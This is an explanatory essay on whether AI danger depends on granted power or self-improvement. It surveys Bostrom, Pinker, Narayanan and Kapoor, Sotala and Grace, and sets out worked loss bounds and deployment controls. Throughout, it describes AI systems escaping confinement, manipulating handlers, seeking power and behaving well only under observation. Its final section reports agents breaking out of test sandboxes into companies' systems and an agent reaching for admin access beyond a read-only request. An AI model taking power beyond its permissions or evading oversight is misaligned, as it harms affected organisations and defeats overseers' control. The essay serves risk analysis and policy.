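# Does an AI's danger depend on being given power or the ability to improve itself?

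## The argument and what it assumes

Computer scientists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause a catastrophe, and about what would have to happen first. A catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over the direction of society. Some of them think an AI system can do that much harm only if someone gives it enough power, or the ability to improve itself at an accelerating rate. They also think companies that fear lawsuits and lost customers will mostly avoid doing either.

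A good deal of policy depends on whether limits on power are enough. If they are, governments can concentrate on how organisations use AI. Otherwise, the aims of the systems matter too, and perhaps also how fast companies build them.

### The argument in steps

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it has great power, or if it can improve itself at an accelerating rate.
2. It has either of these only if a person or an organisation grants it.
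3. Liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one causes) and commercial interest make such grants rare.
4. So an AI system in a typical deployment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on what "power" and "grant" mean. Capability is what an AI system can do if someone supplies the means. Power is the ability to change the world, and it requires both capability and access to money, machines, other computer systems and people. For example, a model capable of running an electricity grid has no power over a grid it isn't connected to.

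Most of the dispute concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent's permissions are the specific actions it may take and the resources it may use, such as a file, an account or a budget. The developer is the company that builds and trains the model, and the deployer is the company, agency or person that puts it to use. They are sometimes the same, as in internal deployment, where a developer uses its own models inside the company, including to build the next ones.

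Suppose an electricity company buys an agent to plan its maintenance and lets it read sensor data and draft work orders. This is granted power, because someone decided to give it to the agent. If the agent finds a password in an old log file and uses it to enter the system that switches the lines, it has taken power that the company didn't give it. Now suppose the agent never uses the password, but over three years the staff let it order parts, then reassign crews, then switch lines during storms, because waiting for a signature once led to an hour of blackout. Each grant was small and sensible, and nobody decided to put the agent in charge of the grid, but by the end it more or less runs the grid. Power that builds up this way is accumulated power.

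None of this is dangerous unless something goes wrong with what the agent does. The usual worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person intends the harm and the system does what the person asks.

### Three claims that people run together

The four steps contain three claims with very different kinds of support.

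Harm requires power almost by definition, since power is the ability to change the world and a catastrophe is a very large change to it. People who worry about AI accept this as readily as people who don't. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, writes in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that loss of control may arise when an AI system can act in the world without humans checking its actions. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* makes the same point in economic terms. An AI needs resources both to get better at a job and to gain power over people, but only the power is a threat.

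The definition leaves open how much power is enough, and the amount may be much less than control of the world. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala coined the term "Major Strategic Advantage" for an advantage large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. Sotala (2018) notes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that an AI that acted too early and failed to take over might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

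The argument's opening step lists self-improvement alongside power, which is a little odd because self-improvement does no harm by itself. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If the loop keeps speeding up, so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, people call it an intelligence explosion. The loop raises capability, but that capability still has to turn into power before it affects anything outside the computer.

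The disputed claim is that an AI can gain power only through someone's decision. The password and the three years of small permissions both look like counterexamples. A defender can fairly answer that every permission was somebody's decision, and that leaving a password in a log file is plain negligence. But this answer weakens the argument, because although liability and commercial caution can deter a company from a choice it recognises as dangerous, it is much less clear that they deter a choice nobody in the company thought of as being about power.

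The remaining claim, that such grants will be rare, is a prediction about how companies will behave. According to *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition and liability will restrain AI systems as they restrain companies. If a household robot stabs its owner by mistake, the family can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand, and over time manufacturers build robots that do not stab people. The reply on the same page is that this works only for AI systems that stay within the legal order, and the concern is about systems that bypass or destroy it.

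The word "rare" also needs a denominator, such as the number of deployments. If each deployment has an independent chance *p* of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe among *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, each deployment is very safe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million deployments is about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real deployments are neither independent nor equally risky. Still, the example shows that the argument's conclusion about typical deployments can be true and leave open whether a catastrophe is likely at all, which is what people usually want to know.

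An engineer at an electricity company can accept that an AI needs power to do harm and still reject the argument's other assumptions. She agrees that an agent that only reads sensors cannot black out a region. But she has watched her company's agent get one permission after another, so she doubts that an AI gains power only when someone decides to give it. She also knows that neighbouring companies give their agents the same permissions to save the same hour of work, so she doubts that companies will hold back.

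### The paperclip machine and Pinker's objection

The argument is usually aimed at a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change this goal, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its programmers meant well but made a big mistake in designing its goals.

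Bostrom argued that this machine would gain power through its own capabilities, without anyone having to grant it. A superintelligence could design better hardware for itself and rewrite its own source code, so the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. It could copy itself almost for free and invent new weapons. Even on an isolated computer with only a text interface, it might persuade its handlers to release it. Bostrom cited an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as preliminary evidence for this last point. Since he saw little hope of withholding power from such a machine, he proposed giving it philanthropy as its top goal.

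In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the story refutes itself. It requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works", and a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter yet too stupid to understand what its makers meant. He adds that without human cooperation, an AI that sought power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, he argues, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to supply them and robotic limbs, which it could get only if people worked to give it control of vast portions of the engineered world.

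That is a strong form of the claim that power must be granted. To support the claim that people will not grant it, Pinker relies more on the safety culture of rich societies than on the courts. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics.

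The safety record is impressive, but it comes from learning from many accidents that society survived, and it may not carry over to an accident that could happen only once. Pinker also pictures engineers surrendering total control all at once. That is unlikely, but control can also pass gradually, as it did when society came to depend on electricity companies. His account of the machines is dated too, because he was writing about programs that mapped well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, which is a poor description of an agent.

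Another way to attack the paperclip story is to doubt the AI's aims, leaving its power aside. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein point out that language models learn by imitating human text and, as a result, seem to have vaguely human-like goals. They find it hard to imagine one consuming the solar system to recount its paperclips. But they aren't fully reassured, because newer reasoning models go through further training that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, which could bring strange aims back. Even human-like systems might also compete with humans for scarce resources. Much of the appeal of the argument from power is that, if it works, it works whatever the AI's aims turn out to be.

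### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest current version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. In their view, it may transform society but remains a tool that people can keep under control.

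Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the word "intelligence" and argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In the feared chain of events, rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so anyone who wants to prevent that loss must intervene later in the chain. Bostrom and those who share his outlook doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from acquiring power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit its power, through measures ranging from audits to narrow access rights, and rely on its aims as little as possible. They also predict that markets will push companies to do the same, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

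Their answer to the paperclip machine depends on how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible may, if it takes the order literally, ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner will then switch it off, and its makers will redesign it. A system has to behave well in many minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one, so the over-literal machine never reaches that stage.

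This assumes that good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in important ones. The assumption would fail for a system that behaved well only while it was weak or under observation, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They regard deception as an important engineering problem, but think the people checking the system have the advantage because they can examine its internals and use other AI systems to help. Much of the disagreement is about whether such checks would work, since Bostrom's side expects a sufficiently capable system to defeat them.

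They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Astronomers gave YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or one, and better measurements could settle which. The chance of nuclear war is different, because more observation will not reveal a hidden answer.

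Narayanan and Kapoor's position is in several ways more modest than the four-step argument. They describe what they consider the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They want regulation wherever companies can push the consequences of poor safety onto others. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they admit that a deployer might be so large that its failure could bring down civilisation, in which case its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. They also concede that human approval of every action rarely lasts, because the human starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful rival wins the business. This is close to how the electricity company's agent came to run the grid, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of automating whole tasks to act as a natural check.

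The two authors deliberately wrote little about self-improvement in their 2025 essay. In September 2025, they explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference lecture in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explained why he was not very worried about self-improvement.

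Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view of control more. In the 2025 newsletter they wrote that controlling AI without relying on its aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they add that controlling agents is "not a solved problem", that control will keep pace with capability only if companies and governments invest enough in it, and that policymakers should make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic, but a defender of the four-step argument who cites them should cite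 this later position.

Other critics reject the framework itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not be an ordinary technology, because people may be unable to control it without technical breakthroughs.

### Sotala's list of routes

An early and systematic reply to the argument is nine years older than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, was answering people who said that AI is no threat because its makers will keep it confined. He listed the ways in which an AI might come to act autonomously all the same:

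- It escapes, by manipulating people or by exploiting a weakness in the security around it.
- Its owners release it for profit, or because competitors have released theirs.
- Someone releases it on ethical, aesthetic or philosophical grounds, for instance in the belief that confining it is wrong.
- Its makers release it because they are confident, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe.
- Someone releases it out of desperation, when dying or losing a war.
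- It stays confined, but people follow its advice so regularly that in effect it makes the decisions.

Sotala called the scenarios disjunctive, meaning that any one of them could be enough, so blocking one achieves little if the others remain possible.

The list is less of a refutation than it first appears once its routes are sorted by the kind of power involved. An AI that escapes takes power, and one whose advice people habitually follow accumulates it. The other four routes are all decisions to release the system. They don't challenge the claim that power must be granted, only the claim that people will rarely grant it. Sotala agreed that the cost of a malfunction might hold back large, established companies, but observed that their caution gives start-ups a reason to go further. He also pointed to automated trading, where firms still trust systems with enormous sums even though a software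 glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

His remarks on advice are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. Officials often follow procedure to the letter because it protects them from blame, and following an AI system's recommendation would protect them even better. The fear of blame that is supposed to make organisations cautious about AI therefore gives their officials a reason to defer to it.

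Sotala's list doesn't include estimates of how likely each route is. He set out to show that several routes exist, which is a weaker claim than that anyone will take them. The routes also don't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the preceding post of the series, Sotala (2016) described AI systems making up a growing part of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to give them still more control. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes the same two possibilities in the general case for AI risk: AI systems gain overwhelming power suddenly, perhaps through a cycle of self-improvement, or they gradually gain power and resources because they are better than people at getting them.

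### What is left to evidence

By definition, an AI needs power to cause harm, but most other questions about the danger can't be settled by definition. One is how AI systems get the permissions they have today, and whether anyone keeps track of the total. Another is whether they obtain power that nobody meant to give them, and whether this happens outside tests that researchers designed to tempt them. It is also an open question whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress in a self-improvement loop, or whether shortages of computing power and slow experiments would hold them back. If no such loop ever starts, ordinary progress may or may not be enough for a catastrophe.

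Other questions concern the companies. Would a court make a developer or a deployer pay for the harm its agent did, and would that threat still deter a company if the harm exceeded the value of everything it owned? Do customers punish companies that control their agents poorly, or reward whichever company automates first? And how much of the danger comes from typical deployments, when armed forces and the developers' own research departments also use these systems?

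## How an AI system is given power

A company that deploys an AI agent gives it power through specific permissions, and rarely considers how much power to give it overall. The company decides which database the agent may open, how large a payment it may make, and whether someone must approve the payment first. Each decision changes how much harm one failure can do, and for a simple deployment anyone can estimate the worst case with a rough calculation.

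### What a deployer grants

Suppose an online shop wants an AI model to handle refunds. Without tools, the model can only write text, and no refund is issued until a person acts on that text.

The shop therefore first gives the model a set of tools, which are software it can use to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. Each tool lets the model take a new kind of action and make a new kind of mistake. The model might misread an order it looks up, for example, and once it has a refund tool, it might also pay the wrong customer.

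Most tools need credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let a user into other systems. Credentials often give access to more than the task requires. The shop may want its agent to see one order at a time, but the key it gives the agent works for the whole customer database. Six cyber security agencies from five countries warn about this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Their examples are a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They say an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

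An AI agent's spending limit caps how much it can lose in a single transaction. If an agent can refund at most $200 at a time, one wrong refund costs at most $200. An agent that pays suppliers may need a limit of $200,000, and then one misread invoice could cost that much.

The shop also has to decide whether the agent may act without approval. Requiring approval gives a person the chance to catch mistakes, and it slows the agent down. If an employee has to confirm each refund and can handle sixty an hour, the agent can't issue more than sixty wrong refunds an hour. Without the employee, the agent can issue refunds as fast as the software allows.

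Running time matters because an agent can repeat a mistake, or build on it, until somebody stops it. An agent that runs overnight can keep doing this until morning, while one that shuts down after handling a single customer can't do much damage. Agents that run for a long time also tend to act without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduces a setting for its coding agent, explains that users who must approve every action can't start a large task and walk away.

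Running more copies of an agent multiplies everything described so far. If the shop runs ten agents during a sale and all ten have the same faulty instruction, it loses money ten times as fast. People may also pay less attention to each copy. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions going in parallel and checks on them only when he needs to.

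An agent with access to physical systems can cause harm that nobody can undo, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, whereas the shop can ask a customer to return a refund. The agent doesn't have to be fast or clever to cause such harm, since control of a single valve may be enough. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. He argues that control can make great harm possible without much intelligence, and cites rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state.

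### The most that one failure can cost

For harm that comes in units, such as dollars, a simple formula gives an upper limit:

largest loss before anyone intervenes = actions per hour × largest permitted action × hours to detection

It assumes the worst, namely that every action is wrong and as large as the rules allow. Here it is with invented numbers.

| Invented case | Actions per hour | Largest action | Hours to detection | Largest loss |
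|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 500 | $200 | 8 | $800,000 |
| Payments agent | 20 | $250,000 | 8 | $40 million |
| The same refund fault at 10,000 companies | 5 million | $200 | 8 | $8 billion |

The payments agent is 25 times slower than the refund agent but can lose 50 times as much, because each of its actions can be much larger. A deployer who worries mainly about busy agents will therefore overlook the one that can lose more. The last row is harder to reconcile with the argument that danger requires a large grant of power. Its total is $8 billion, even though no company in it gave its agent more authority than a junior clerk has.

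The formula doesn't include the agent's goals or intelligence. If the limits hold, the shop can lose at most $800,000, whether the cause is a simple bug or a brilliant saboteur.

Money is the easy case, though, and even a loss of $8 billion falls far short of a catastrophe. Physical harm has to be measured in other units. In another invented example, an agent can make 20 switching operations an hour on an electricity grid, each affecting up to 5,000 homes. If the operators notice a fault after half an hour, the agent may already have cut off 50,000 homes. Quick detection limits the number of homes affected, but it doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator has stopped.

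### Limits that lower the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a long list of ways to keep control of AI systems. Many come from older branches of engineering, and most work by lowering one of the numbers in the formula.

Least privilege, a principle from cyber security, means that an actor gets access only to what its task requires. The shop's agent would get a key that opens one order at a time and nothing in the payroll system. A spending cap applies the same idea to money. If the shop's refunds normally come to about $30,000 a day, it can set a daily total of $50,000 on top of the $200 limit. This reduces its largest loss in a day from $800,000 to $50,000.

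They also propose making actions reversible, an idea from the study of how people use computers. If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours, a fault that somebody notices after eight hours costs it very little. It is hard to know in advance which actions need this treatment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a case, reported by ABC News in August, in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The harm was tiny, but it fell on a stranger, and a company adding up its own possible losses might not count it.

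Audits check a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring tracks it while it runs. Narayanan and Kapoor also want circuit breakers, which automatically halt a system when it crosses a preset threshold. Stock markets introduced new ones after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. If a circuit breaker stopped the refund agent after 15 minutes of unusual activity, the largest loss would fall to $25,000. A fail-safe makes a system default to something harmless when it malfunctions. For example, an agent that lost its connection to the order database would issue no refunds until the connection came back.

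Official advice has moved in the same direction. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, logs of what agents do, and mechanisms to halt them. In their joint guidance, however, the six agencies are stricter than Narayanan and Kapoor. They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They urge caution partly because the security tools for agents have gaps, the standards are immature, and rules written for human staff don't always apply to agents.

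Compulsory delays can also limit an AI system, and may work especially well against very capable ones. Luuk simulated agents that search many possible steps, most of them useless, for those that increase their capabilities. In the model, intelligence is the chance of picking the most useful step instead of a random one. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When some steps required authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times faster, because both agents had to wait equally long.

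Compulsory waiting reduces a faster agent's relative advantage. If one agent needs 10 hours and another needs 90, the first is nine times as fast. Adding 20 hours of waiting to both makes the times 30 and 110 hours, so the first is less than four times as fast. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of his theory, not as a model of real AI systems, and its agents cannot avoid the waiting. He accepts that real agents might find a way to, especially where everything is digital and money or computing resources can move at machine speed. He therefore recommends requiring physical keys and the consent of several people for the most important actions.

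### Why approval of every action does not last

The most obvious limit on an agent is to have a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that this will rarely last, because it removes much of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor wins the business.

The refund agent shows why. At 500 refunds an hour, one employee has about seven seconds to review each. Giving every refund a full minute would take more than eight employees doing nothing else, and the shop bought the agent to save that labour. A rival that lets its agent work without review avoids those wages. The shop can keep one employee and accept seven-second reviews, but approval that hurried protects very little. Reviewers need time, information, competence and a practical ability to refuse, as Sienicki and Sienicki note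 in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of the rubber-stamp claim. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one of the coding agent's requests for permission. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The paper also states that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests, but that figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless.

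The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most approvals with an automated check, which caught 89 per cent of the same commands. Its data from real use also favour the automated check, though by a smaller margin. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, the test would have to be very biased for its 13.6 per cent figure to be consistent with good supervision.

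The evidence for the other half of the claim, that careful companies lose business, is weaker. Anthropic says that business users who adopt the automated check produce about 25 per cent more finished changes to their code. A manager would find a difference that large hard to ignore, but it may partly reflect which users adopt the check, and it compares two ways of using one product, not two competing firms.

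People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents for approval, but 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Human review may therefore work if companies save it for a few important decisions, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

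The reviewer and the automated check both make a bad action less likely, but the largest possible loss still depends on the agent's permissions. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed about one dangerous command in nine. That miss rate may be acceptable for an agent with a $200 limit, but not for one that controls a dam.

### Whether a clever system could do without grants

These limits would matter less if a sufficiently intelligent system could gain power on its own. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on the case for AI risk, doubts that intelligence alone would be enough. She argues that human power comes mostly from society and that individual cleverness adds rather little.

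Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from overseas. He benefits from knowledge that other people accumulated over thousands of years, and from banks and communications that let him deal with strangers. How much he can do with these depends on his place in society, including whether he has a job, legal rights and people who listen to him. An AI system would depend on society in the same way. People could refuse to trust it or to let it own property, and any money it earned would go to its owners.

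For the same reason, Grace expects an AI system somewhat smarter than a person to achieve far less than whole institutions do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, worked on it. Grace also does not think that greater intelligence generally brings control over others. Elephants do not control gnats, for example, and people with an IQ of 130 earn, by her rough figures, only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

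Some of these examples are stronger than others. Elephants have no obvious use for control over gnats. The income figures compare people who all think at roughly human speed and cannot copy themselves, so they are weak evidence about systems without those limits. The Manhattan Project is a better example because it shows how much labour a great achievement can take, but copying an AI system would supply that labour. If somebody paid for the computers, a hundred thousand copies of a capable system could do much of the thinking of a hundred thousand people, although experiments and construction would still take time.

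Grace raises many of these objections to her own argument. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily surpass people at extracting what they need from humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another, which might put them in an even better position than comparing intelligence alone suggests. She is less sure about knowledge that nobody has written down, such as habits that people copy from each other or know-how built into a factory, though she thinks AI systems could probably get that too if people gave them the same opportunities. She also leaves open how much thinking AI systems will do in total and how much of it will serve their own aims. And she worries that persuasive systems might talk people into giving them power. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

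In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that the objections disappear once someone states the case for risk slightly differently. For instance, a version that relied on many copies of an AI working together would avoid the comparison with a lone genius, but her point about access would still apply because the copies would need computers to run on and some way to act.

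The biggest change since Grace wrote in August 2022 is how much access companies give AI systems. She described a possible world in which AI systems own no property, receive no pay and are widely distrusted, which keeps them weak. An agent today still owns no property, but it doesn't need any if it has the password to a company's bank account. Her argument is therefore good support for the claim that an AI system's power depends on what society allows, but much weaker support for the claim that society will allow little.

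### Where the bound fails

The loss formula works only if the deployer knows the largest action its agents can take and how many agents may fail together, and often the deployer knows neither.

Permissions can combine to give an agent more power than any one of them gives alone. Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to $10,000 and may also update suppliers' bank details. A reviewer who checks each permission separately will record a limit of $10,000 for the first and perhaps nothing for the second, because it moves no money. But if the agent enters a wrong account number for a large supplier, the company's staff may send millions to that account. Checking for such effects quickly becomes a lot of work, since 20 permissions form 190 pairs and many larger groups.

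The six agencies' guidance describes a similar hypothetical case. To save trouble, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent, and over time other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The combined permissions increase the largest action the attacker can take through the agent. They also delay detection, because the records look legitimate when a trusted agent has carried out every step.

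Companies that use the same model can also all fail at once. Suppose each of the 10,000 companies with a refund agent has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the full $800,000. If their failures are independent, about 100 companies lose that amount in a typical year, for a total of around $80 million. If they all use one model and the fault lies in the model, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they lose $8 billion together. The average yearly loss is $80 million either way, but only the shared model can produce a disaster, which is why insurers fear simultaneous losses. No company can see this from its own records, because its own risk is the same in both cases.

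Connections between services increase the danger, since one company's failure may become another's bad input. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that systems sharing a model or data can make correlated errors without deliberate coordination, and that dependencies between institutions can then spread the damage. As an example of a dangerously large deployer, Narayanan and Kapoor describe one whose agent controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They consider such concentration a bigger problem than AI accidents and propose keeping control decentralised. However, even ten thousand separate companies are not decentralised if they all rent the same model.

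The formula also treats an agent's permissions as fixed, but an agent that can edit its own spending limit or obtain a more powerful credential can exceed the limit its deployer set. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check blocked the attempt. Otherwise, the worst case for an agent meant only to read bills would have been anything an administrator can do. The number of copies may also change after deployment, because some agents can create others to handle parts of a task.

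## How an AI system can gain power that nobody decided to grant

A deployer's limits on an AI agent protect the deployer only while the agent stays within them. If the agent takes power by using a password it was never given, the damage it can do is limited only by what that password opens. An agent can also accumulate power without breaking any limit, and this may be harder to undo. An electricity company can change a password in an afternoon, but it may need years to retrain engineers who have forgotten how to run the grid without the agent.

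### Why an agent might take power

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a warehouse stocked. Money would help, because the agent could order more. Access to the suppliers' systems would help too, and so would staying switched on, since the agent can't order anything once it's shut down. The same things would help an agent whose task was to cure a disease or win an election. Writers on AI risk use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different goals have reason to obtain the same means. This applies even to an agent that doesn't value power for its own sake.

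Instrumental convergence can also turn systems with compatible goals into rivals. In her AI Impacts essay, Katja Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they will compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

An agent that has a reason to take power won't necessarily take it. Its goal has to reach far enough into the future for the effort to pay off. In another of Grace's examples, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. People plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so Grace sees limited commercial reason to train AI systems with very long-range goals, although such goals might emerge from training anyway.

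The agent also has to pursue its goal rather single-mindedly. The theory best fits a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action scores highest on one fixed measure. Grace points out that no physical system can fully be one because the calculation is too large, and that real systems lie on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from a thermostat to something closer to a maximiser, such as a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A robot that tidied a house by following a huge number of if-then rules could do the job well without looking for strange new methods. If single-minded machines tend to have nasty side effects, customers may well prefer robots of this kind.

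The agent also needs an opportunity, such as an unprotected credential or a person who will do what it asks. Least privilege and similar limits work mostly by removing these opportunities.

Finally, taking power has to promise a better result than staying within the limits. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, and anyone who catches it breaking a limit will switch it off. Let *s* be its chance of finishing within the limits, *q* its chance of breaking them without anyone stopping it, and *g* its chance of finishing once it has done so. Breaking the limits is the better bet when

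*q* × *g* > *s*

If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing a routine task within its limits (*s* = 0.95), breaking them improves its chances only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of getting away with it, even if success would then be certain. If the task is impossible within the limits, *s* is zero, and any chance of success from breaking them is better than none. The inequality leaves out how much the agent cares about respecting its limits, which would give it a further reason to stay within them.

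### Whether seizing control is worth the trouble

Grace doubts that seizing control of the world would often pass such a test. She gives the example of wanting some good romance in her life. Controlling the universe would probably help, she grants, but getting that control would be so difficult and take so many resources that she finds the idea laughable. She thinks the same is true of almost every human goal. She also imagines superintelligent systems that try to raise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People end up buying too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone is never the best strategy.

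Grace anticipates the usual reply, that takeover would be far easier for an AI system than for a person because the AI would be better placed to get rid of humanity and to survive without human civilisation. She accepts that it would probably be easier, but asks whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the best one available. She regards this as an unanswered quantitative question.

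This objection works well against the paperclip machine, which goes after everything at once, but much less well against smaller acts of taking. An agent gives up almost nothing by using a stolen password, so even a modest improvement in its chances could make that worthwhile. Greater capability doesn't clearly make the problem worse, because a more capable agent is more likely to get away with breaking a limit but also more likely to finish the task without breaking one. The incentive is strongest when people give a capable agent a task it cannot finish without breaking a limit.

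### What agents have taken so far

In July 2026, during internal cyber security tests, several OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also had a case that week. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test with deliberately loose safeguards.

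The OpenAI case gives considerable support to worries about AI. No one had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so the agents took power that no one had given them. The case also fits the theory uncomfortably well. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the agents as a group. They had no goal that reached beyond the test. A plan to take over the world may require long-range goals, but an agent can evidently start collecting resources without them.

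The agents were also in the position where the inequality gives the weakest protection. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents gained nothing from their efforts. Many already had the answer they needed but continued because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. Because an agent acts on the result it expects, a company that has made misbehaviour unprofitable can still be harmed by an agent that wrongly expects to profit.

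A defender of the argument from power can point to what people had already supplied. OpenAI had given these agents tools, a lot of computing time and the job of breaking into software, and it had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. Anthropic's models did not have to force their way onto the internet, because a "configuration error" had given them access, as bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports. The known damage was also modest. OpenAI's agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

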